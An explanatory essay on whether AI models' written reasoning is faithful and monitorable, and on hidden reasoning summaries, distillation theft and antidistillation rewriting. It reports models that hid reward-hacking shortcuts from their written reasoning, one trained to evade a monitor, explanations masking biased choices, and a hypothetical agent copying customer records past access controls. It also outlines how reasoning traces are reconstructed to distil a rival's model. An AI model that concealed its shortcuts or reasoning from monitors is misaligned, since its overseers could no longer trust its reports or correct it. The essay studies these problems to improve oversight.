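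$$\int_0^1 \left(1 - m(t)\right) dt$$

If 60% of answers match with no reasoning and the share rises steadily to 100% with the full text, the area is 0.2. If every answer matched from the start, the area would be zero, which would suggest that the model wrote its reasoning to fit an answer it had already reached.

The second version inserts mistakes. In the apple problem, the researchers could change "5 − 2 = 3" to "5 − 2 = 4". A model that relies on the steps it wrote should output "4", while one that had already worked out the answer will probably still output "3".

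Both versions measure whether the model depends on its text, which is only part of faithfulness. A model that can solve the problem again without its text gets a low score even if its original reasoning was accurate. It may also correct the planted mistake without comment.

A changed answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was complete either. Suppose the bank's language model refuses applicants who have both a low income and a certain postcode, but its written reasoning mentions only income. If the researchers edit that reasoning to say that an applicant's income is high, the model may approve her. The reasoning would pass the test because the model used it, even though it left out the postcode.

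### Predicting the model's next answer

Someone who understands why a model gave one answer should be able to predict its answers to related questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, turned this idea into a test called counterfactual simulatability. If a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The researchers then ask the model about penguins to check that prediction.

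For each explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models generate a set of related questions. People judged which answer, if any, the explanation implied for each one. If $C^*$ is the set of questions for which it implied an answer, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{questions in } C^* \text{ that the model answers as implied}}{\text{all questions in } C^*}$$

A second measure, generality, is higher when the questions in $C^*$ are more varied. It prevents an explanation from scoring well overall just because it applies to almost nothing else.

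The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. On yes-or-no questions that require several steps of factual reasoning, precision was about 80%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Reasoning written before the answer was not substantially more precise than an explanation written after it. This is surprising if the chain of thought is part of the calculation, but the questions may have been easy enough for the models to answer without writing out their reasoning.

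To check the measure, Chen and colleagues had a model explain the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure can detect explanations that don't fit the model's behaviour. The check also shows that a model will readily argue for an answer it would not have given.

Chen and colleagues found no correlation between precision and plausibility, which they measured by asking people how factually correct and coherent the explanations were. More convincing explanations therefore did not help people predict the models any better. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, because people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader of this sensible explanation would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it isn't. Chen and colleagues concluded that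 training models for human approval might not make their explanations more precise. But more plausible explanations were no less precise either, so the study gives no evidence of a trade-off between precision and plausibility.

A precision of 80% doesn't show how much the explanation contributed, because a reader might have predicted many of the answers without it. Mayne and colleagues therefore had other language models predict each answer twice, once with the explanation and once without. They report the gain as a share of the largest gain possible:

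$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 75% to 80%, it removes a fifth of the errors, so its normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is 20%. NSG uses the same subtraction as marginal leakage, but here a large difference is desirable.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions about heart disease, income, staff turnover and similar subjects. Each pair described two people or situations that differed in at most two features. The researchers took most of these from real datasets because invented changes can produce patients who make no medical sense. They kept the two questions similar because a very different second question would test the model's knowledge of the world more than the accuracy of its explanation.

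Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and NSG ranged from 11% to 37%. The result also held when the predictors read the chain of thought instead of the explanation intended for users. Larger models gave better explanations in the Qwen 3 family, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary models. Asking models to reason harder improved the explanations only slightly.

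Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it causes all five predictors to be wrong. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one question, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, which shows that its choice depended on who would die and not on the plausible principle it had cited.

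That example looks like a model covering up a bias, but most of the misleading explanations didn't fit this pattern. On the income question, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the two people differed in education as when they didn't, while differences in sex, race or age had no such effect. Mayne and colleagues think that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the features that matter most.

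Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. They take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. A less ambitious interpretation is that a model which tends to give education a lot of weight may also tend to write about education, without drawing on the calculation behind a particular answer. That would also make its own explanations more informative than another model's.

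An explanation that predicts nothing about a model's behaviour is probably unfaithful, but one that predicts it well may still leave out the real reason. Lakkaraju and Bastani proved that an explanation can agree with a model on every case and still hide which facts the model uses. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a measure of how useful an explanation is, which seems safer than treating it as a measure of faithfulness.

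### Why incomplete reasoning can still be useful

Agarwal and colleagues say that self-explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful, and the tests support them. Whether written reasoning is still useful depends on what the reader needs it for. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know every factor that counted against her, so one omission may mislead her. Someone who supervises an AI agent, a model that carries out a long task by itself, may only need to notice when it is planning something harmful.

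Suppose an agent decides to copy a company's customer records to an outside server. It has to find the records, get past the access controls and choose a destination. If this takes more steps than the model can carry out in its layers alone, it has to write down part of the plan. The agent might not mention that a phrase in its instructions gave it the idea, and it would then fail a test of whether it discloses such hints, but the supervisor could still read the plan and stop the agent.

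OpenAI reports in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. Korbak and colleagues (2025) cautiously support such monitoring in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They accept that it misses some misbehaviour, as every known oversight method does, and recommend using it alongside other safety methods. They also warn that it may be fragile and ask developers to consider how their training decisions affect it.

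The argument that a model's written reasoning is faithful because the model needs it as working space is strongest when the task is too hard to do without writing. A model can decide to refuse a loan without writing out any steps, so the need for working space does little to make its stated reasons faithful. Even on a hard task, the model may leave out steps or write them in a way that readers can't understand.

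### Training that changed the text more than the behaviour

Training can make written reasoning look better without improving the behaviour it describes. Models sometimes learn shortcuts that earn a reward without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a clear case of reasoning improving only in appearance, from a run in which training put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning.

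*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures showing that, during training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Together, these figures imply a large increase in unmentioned shortcuts. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, it left about 11 unmentioned. After a 26% rise, it would take 126 and leave about 46 unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. This is a rough estimate, because the 26% refers to suspicious features and not to confirmed shortcuts. Still, a supervisor who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, although it had grown.

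For comparison, Google hid the reasoning from the training process in a similar run, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures may not carry over to a larger one.

This kind of training has the same plausibility problem. When training puts pressure on a model's reasoning, the model can behave better, but it can also just write reasoning that shows no sign of bad behaviour.

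The damage may not occur every time. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded models' written reasoning during training, and presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning harder to monitor. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The effect probably depends on how strong the pressure is, how long it lasts and how easily the model can satisfy it by changing only its words.

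It may also be possible to train in the opposite direction. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information,

$$I(C; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid C)$$

where $C$ is the chain of thought, $Y$ the output and $H$ the uncertainty about the output in bits. A reader who thinks approval and refusal equally likely has one bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning makes the reader 90% sure, and rightly so, about 0.47 bits remain, so it has supplied 0.53.

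Bakker and Anwar tested this method on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one trained to evade a monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. On models with undamaged reasoning, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. The method needs no monitor during training, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool. But text can help predict an output without giving the reason for it, as when a model writes "I will refuse this applicant" before refusing.

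### How informative visible reasoning remains

The usefulness of a chain of thought depends partly on how much a model can do without one, and that ability is changing quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out their working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the models tested earlier had managed only problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Models can therefore complete more and more tasks without putting their plans into words.

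In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI studied what makes a model's written reasoning easier or harder to monitor. Models that had learned to predict text better in pretraining were also better at reasoning without writing out their steps, and some changes to the networks' architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text written by other models could give a model more control over what its written reasoning shows. Developers can't easily avoid the effect of better pretraining, because it is one of the main ways they make models more capable.

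Wang, Low and colleagues call the ability to solve problems silently and the ability to control reasoning imperfect proxies for how well a monitor can follow a model. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write out its steps, and a model that could control its reasoning may have no reason to do so. The researchers still expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as the models become more intelligent.

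AISI reaches a similar conclusion from its tests of models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI says that developers can't yet guarantee that AI systems will always behave as intended, which makes oversight more important. 凤凰网 reports that the institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

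## Hidden reasoning and published summaries

Customers of the largest AI companies usually can't check a model's chain of thought because they can't see it. The companies instead show them a reasoning summary, which is a shortened or rewritten version of the chain of thought.

Suppose the bank rents one of their models to assess loan applications. If the bank's staff could read the model's full reasoning, they could notice when a correct refusal rests on a faulty argument, which *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) treats as the most important case for monitoring. But a rival AI developer could use the same text to train its own model. The text might also reveal the applicant's medical debts or the bank's private instructions to the model, such as its cut-off score.

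### What the companies show

Anthropic says in *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use its Claude models, that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return it only on request. Anthropic gives the reason as "preventing misuse". In *Preserved thinking*, it says more specifically that it encrypts the reasoning to stop others from training models on it without permission.

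OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and supplies a summary only on request. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives "safety" as the reason. The company's current guide also lists safeguards against distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 3 and 2.5 models, describes the same arrangement but gives no reason for withholding the full text. All three companies charge customers for the hidden reasoning as well as the visible answer.

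A model's full reasoning can be available when people download the model and run it themselves. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how developers can pass on the full reasoning of one such model, though OpenAI doesn't offer this for the models it hosts.

### Why reasoning helps a rival

Companies often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. A rival can do the same without permission:

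1. Collect many questions, such as mathematics problems.
2. Submit them to the stronger model, the "teacher", and save its reasoning and answers.
3. Train a weaker model, the "student", to reproduce the saved text.
4. Test the student on new questions.

In the third step, training minimises

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log P_S(r_t \mid q, r_{<t})$$

where $q$ is the question, $r_t$ is the next token of the teacher's text, $r_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $P_S$ is the probability the student gives that token. The penalty is large when the teacher's next token surprises the student.

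Reasoning teaches more than an answer alone because it shows how to reach it. "Income 3, debt 1: refuse" fits countless lending rules. "Twice 3 minus three times 1 is 3, which is below 6, so refuse" gives the bank's full rule. A student model trained on such text also learns to write out its own steps, so it can do longer calculations.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, compared training student models on a teacher's answers alone with training them on its reasoning as well. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning is visible. Before this training, one student, a small Qwen model, scored 28.3% on JEEBench, a set of questions from Indian engineering entrance exams. It scored 21.6% when trained on R1's answers alone and 43.7% when trained on both the answers and the reasoning.

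In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. According to Anthropic, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning, and DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind finished answers and write it out.

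Anthropic says it identified the developers through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies, but didn't publish these records. It has a commercial interest in stopping the practice. It also argues that distilled models can acquire dangerous abilities without the original model's safeguards.

### Whether hiding the reasoning works

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a rival could distil a model without seeing its reasoning. In their method, Trace Inversion, they first take a model with visible reasoning and train a second model to reconstruct that reasoning from the question, the answer and, optionally, a summary. They then apply this second model to the answers and summaries of the model whose reasoning is hidden. Finally, they train a student model on the reconstructed reasoning.

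The table shows the results when R1 was the teacher and the reconstructing model had learned from a much weaker model. MATH500 is a set of competition mathematics problems, and Llama is the second student.

| What the student trained on | MATH500, Qwen | MATH500, Llama | JEEBench, Qwen | JEEBench, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 42.1% | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| The weak model's own reasoning | 63.2% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 11.3% |
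| R1's answers and summaries | 63.0% | 45.8% | 24.0% | 18.2% |
| Reasoning reconstructed without summaries | 66.4% | 44.8% | 29.7% | 16.3% |
| Reasoning reconstructed with summaries | 71.8% | 50.2% | 36.3% | 24.2% |
| R1's real reasoning | 72.2% | 59.6% | 43.7% | 23.8% |

Training on reasoning reconstructed from summaries improved Qwen's JEEBench score about half as much as training on R1's real reasoning did, and improved Llama's just as much. Without summaries, most of the improvement disappeared. A summary can therefore supply much of what a rival needs, and a company gains some protection by withholding the summary as well as the reasoning. On a coding test, Llama got worse even when it trained on the real reasoning.

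Zhang and colleagues also attacked GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model with hidden reasoning. Llama scored 42.1% on MATH500 before any of this training, 16.4% after training on GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries, and 52.4% after training on the reconstructed reasoning. Comparing only the last two scores overstates the benefit of the attack, because training on the answers and summaries made Llama worse. The reconstructing model had also learned from R1 this time, and training Llama directly on R1's visible reasoning gave 59.6%, so a rival training Llama would have done better without GPT-5.4 mini. For Qwen, training on the reconstructions beat training on R1's reasoning by 3.8 points on MATH500 but gave no gain on JEEBench.

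The marginal leakage from GPT-5.4 mini was therefore small in these tests. Zhang and colleagues say that R1 is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, and they expect the attack to help a rival more when the hidden model is much stronger than any model the rival already has. The attack is cheap, since 10,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini cost $173.

Zhang and colleagues say that the reconstructed reasoning doesn't have to match the original in practice, as long as the student improves. In the tests on R1, the reconstructions made with summaries were about 81% as long as the real reasoning and shared only some of its words. When the reconstructing model had learned from R1 itself, Qwen did slightly better at mathematics after training on the reconstructions than after training on R1's real reasoning (74.1% against 72.2%), perhaps because the reconstructions left out R1's dead ends.

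A rival thus needs only plausible reasoning that leads to the right answer, but a customer checking a decision needs the text the model actually wrote. If a company hides that text, the rival can partly make up for the loss with reconstructed reasoning, which cannot replace the original for the customer. Researchers have also recovered hidden reasoning from companies' interfaces. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that the recovered reasoning was about five times as long as the summaries customers saw.

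### Rewriting the reasoning

Some researchers have looked for a version of a model's reasoning that people can use but student models can't learn much from. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called PART, which removes "self-talk" such as "hmm" and "wait" and moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the steps that lead to it.

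The first change relies on how students learn. If $p_i$ is the probability the student gives to each possible next token $i$, and $p_y$ the probability it gives to the teacher's actual token, the squared size of the training signal at the student's output is

$$\sum_i p_i^2 + 1 - 2p_y$$

With only two possible tokens, this is 0.02 when the student gives the right one a probability of 0.9, and 1.62 when that probability is 0.1. Surprising tokens therefore have far more effect on training, and Ding and colleagues found that many of them were self-talk. The second change relies on a difference between reading and writing. People can easily follow a conclusion that comes before its proof, but a model often can't produce the conclusion until it has written the steps.

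Across five student models trained on the same 17,000 examples, PART lowered the average score on four benchmarks by 6 to 11 points. The largest student's average fell from 69.8 to 63.7, so it still learned a lot. A small model can do the rewriting with about 4% more computation, and the teacher's answers stay the same.

Readers seem to lose little by the measures Ding and colleagues used. At one matching threshold, 91% of the original passages still had a close match in PART's version, compared with 18% in a summary. When 31 people compared pairs of texts for informativeness, most rated PART's version about as informative as the original, and people clearly preferred it to the summary. However, the ratings measured how informative the texts seemed, not whether readers could still find mistakes in the reasoning.

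PART can also make the reasoning less faithful while keeping nearly all of its words. Suppose a model writes, "Her income adds 6 points and her debt takes off 3. Wait, is that debt hers? Yes. The total is 3, so refuse." PART might turn this into, "The application should be refused. Her income adds 6 points and her debt takes off 3." The new version leaves out the model's doubt about whose debt it was and suggests that the model decided before it added up the points.

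In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) consider PART good at preserving meaning but weak against distillation. They instead have a language model rewrite the reasoning so that student models learn poorly from it, while keeping its meaning and the correct answer. This reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3% without reducing the teacher's. Stronger students lost more accuracy, which Ma and colleagues take as a sign that capable models learn the "corrupted reasoning patterns" more effectively.

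A customer would also read the same corrupted reasoning. The teacher's accuracy depends only on its final answers, so it can stay high even if the explanation gets worse. Ma and colleagues also use rewriting to plant a watermark, an unusual association that a student model learns in training. The owner can then identify the student with a few questions and almost no false alarms.

A rival can also ignore the rewritten reasoning and reconstruct the reasoning from the answers. Zhang and colleagues conclude that obscuring the reasoning makes models less transparent to users without preventing theft. Their results are less decisive, because reconstructing the reasoning from answers alone helped little when the attacker had learned from only a weak model.

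### What a summary does to faithfulness

A model's chain of thought may misdescribe its calculation, and the published summary may then misdescribe the chain of thought. Suppose a bank's model refuses 100 applicants because of their postcodes. If the chain of thought mentions the postcode in 60 cases and the summary keeps half of those mentions, only 30 summaries give the real reason. In the other 70 cases, the bank couldn't tell from the summary that the reason was missing, or whether the chain of thought or the summary had left it out.

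*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) warns that a summary may leave out hesitation, backtracking and corrections, make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was, or add unsupported claims. Most of these changes would also make the summary more convincing. The paper does not measure the effect of companies' summaries, which it leaves to future work.

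Direct evidence is scarce because outsiders rarely have both the hidden reasoning and its summary. In one example, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 mini to find the number $k$ for which $k\vec{a} + \vec{b}$ is parallel to another vector. According to the summary, the model would first "compute k as a + b", which makes no sense because $k$ is a number and $\vec{a} + \vec{b}$ is a vector. The final answer used the correct expression, so the mistake probably came from the summariser. One example doesn't show how common such mistakes are, and a reader might not notice one in a less mathematical question.

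Other studies instead measure whether summaries are useful. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* describes a test by Algaba and colleagues of how well readers could predict whether a model's answer was correct. The benefit of seeing a summary or the full reasoning depended heavily on how capable the reader was and whether they could see the question. In the exam study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a summary judged slightly fewer answers correctly than those who saw the full reasoning, but the groups were too small for this difference to be strong evidence.

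There is better evidence on how much of a model's reasoning its final answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave models misleading hints and checked whether the reasoning and the final answer acknowledged the hints' influence. In 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning did, the answer didn't. The answer almost never acknowledged a hint's influence when the reasoning didn't. Companies' summaries may preserve many more of these admissions, since a final answer isn't a summary of the reasoning. But the result shows that a reader who sees only the later text can miss most of the admissions in an earlier one.

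### Personal data in the reasoning

Privacy gives companies another reason to withhold a model's full reasoning. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) studied models that act as personal assistants and found that the models' reasoning often contained sensitive data about the user. A model could accidentally include this data in its answer, or an attacker could extract it by planting instructions in text the model reads. Letting a model reason longer made its final answers more cautious but put more private data into the reasoning.

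As with a stolen SHAP report, the person at risk is the one whose case the model is considering. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) treats anyone who later gains access to stored reasoning, for example through monitoring or debugging tools, as a possible attacker. Its measure counts a leak when a personal detail from the user's prompt reappears in the reasoning or the answer. It doesn't count paraphrases, so if a prompt mentions an applicant's cancer and the reasoning refers only to "her chemotherapy", the measure would miss the leak.

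Hiding the reasoning from customers doesn't remove it from stored records. Anthropic says encryption keeps private information in the reasoning hidden from anyone reading a transcript. On some newer models, only the account that created the reasoning, or one linked to it, can reuse it, which limits the damage if a transcript leaks. A summary protects the applicant only if the summariser leaves out her personal details.

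### Access for auditors

A company could show the full reasoning to independent auditors who agree to keep it secret, much as EU law lets a court examine a disputed trade secret. The auditors could then compare the summaries with that reasoning, which customers can't do.

They wouldn't need to read much to find a common fault. If 2% of summaries left out the deciding reason, a random sample of 150 would include at least one of them with a probability of

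$$1 - 0.98^{150} \approx 0.95$$

The auditors would have to choose the sample themselves, because a company could otherwise pick its best summaries. They would also see the personal data in the reasoning, so they would need secure access and a limit on how long they could keep the data.

Auditors can check the summary against the chain of thought, but the chain of thought may itself omit the real reason. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, neither the reasoning nor the answer acknowledged the hint in 11.8% of cases. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a model that concealed information from the user while its reasoning presented this as offering "a different perspective". An auditor could read all of that reasoning and not recognise the concealment. To find such cases, auditors would need to test the model themselves by changing the input or examining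 its activations.

An audit of a sample also wouldn't tell the woman whose loan the bank refused whether her own summary was accurate. The bank may not know either, since the model's supplier shows it only the summary. To contest the refusal, she would need someone with access to the full reasoning to examine her case, and the supplier would need to have kept a record of that reasoning.
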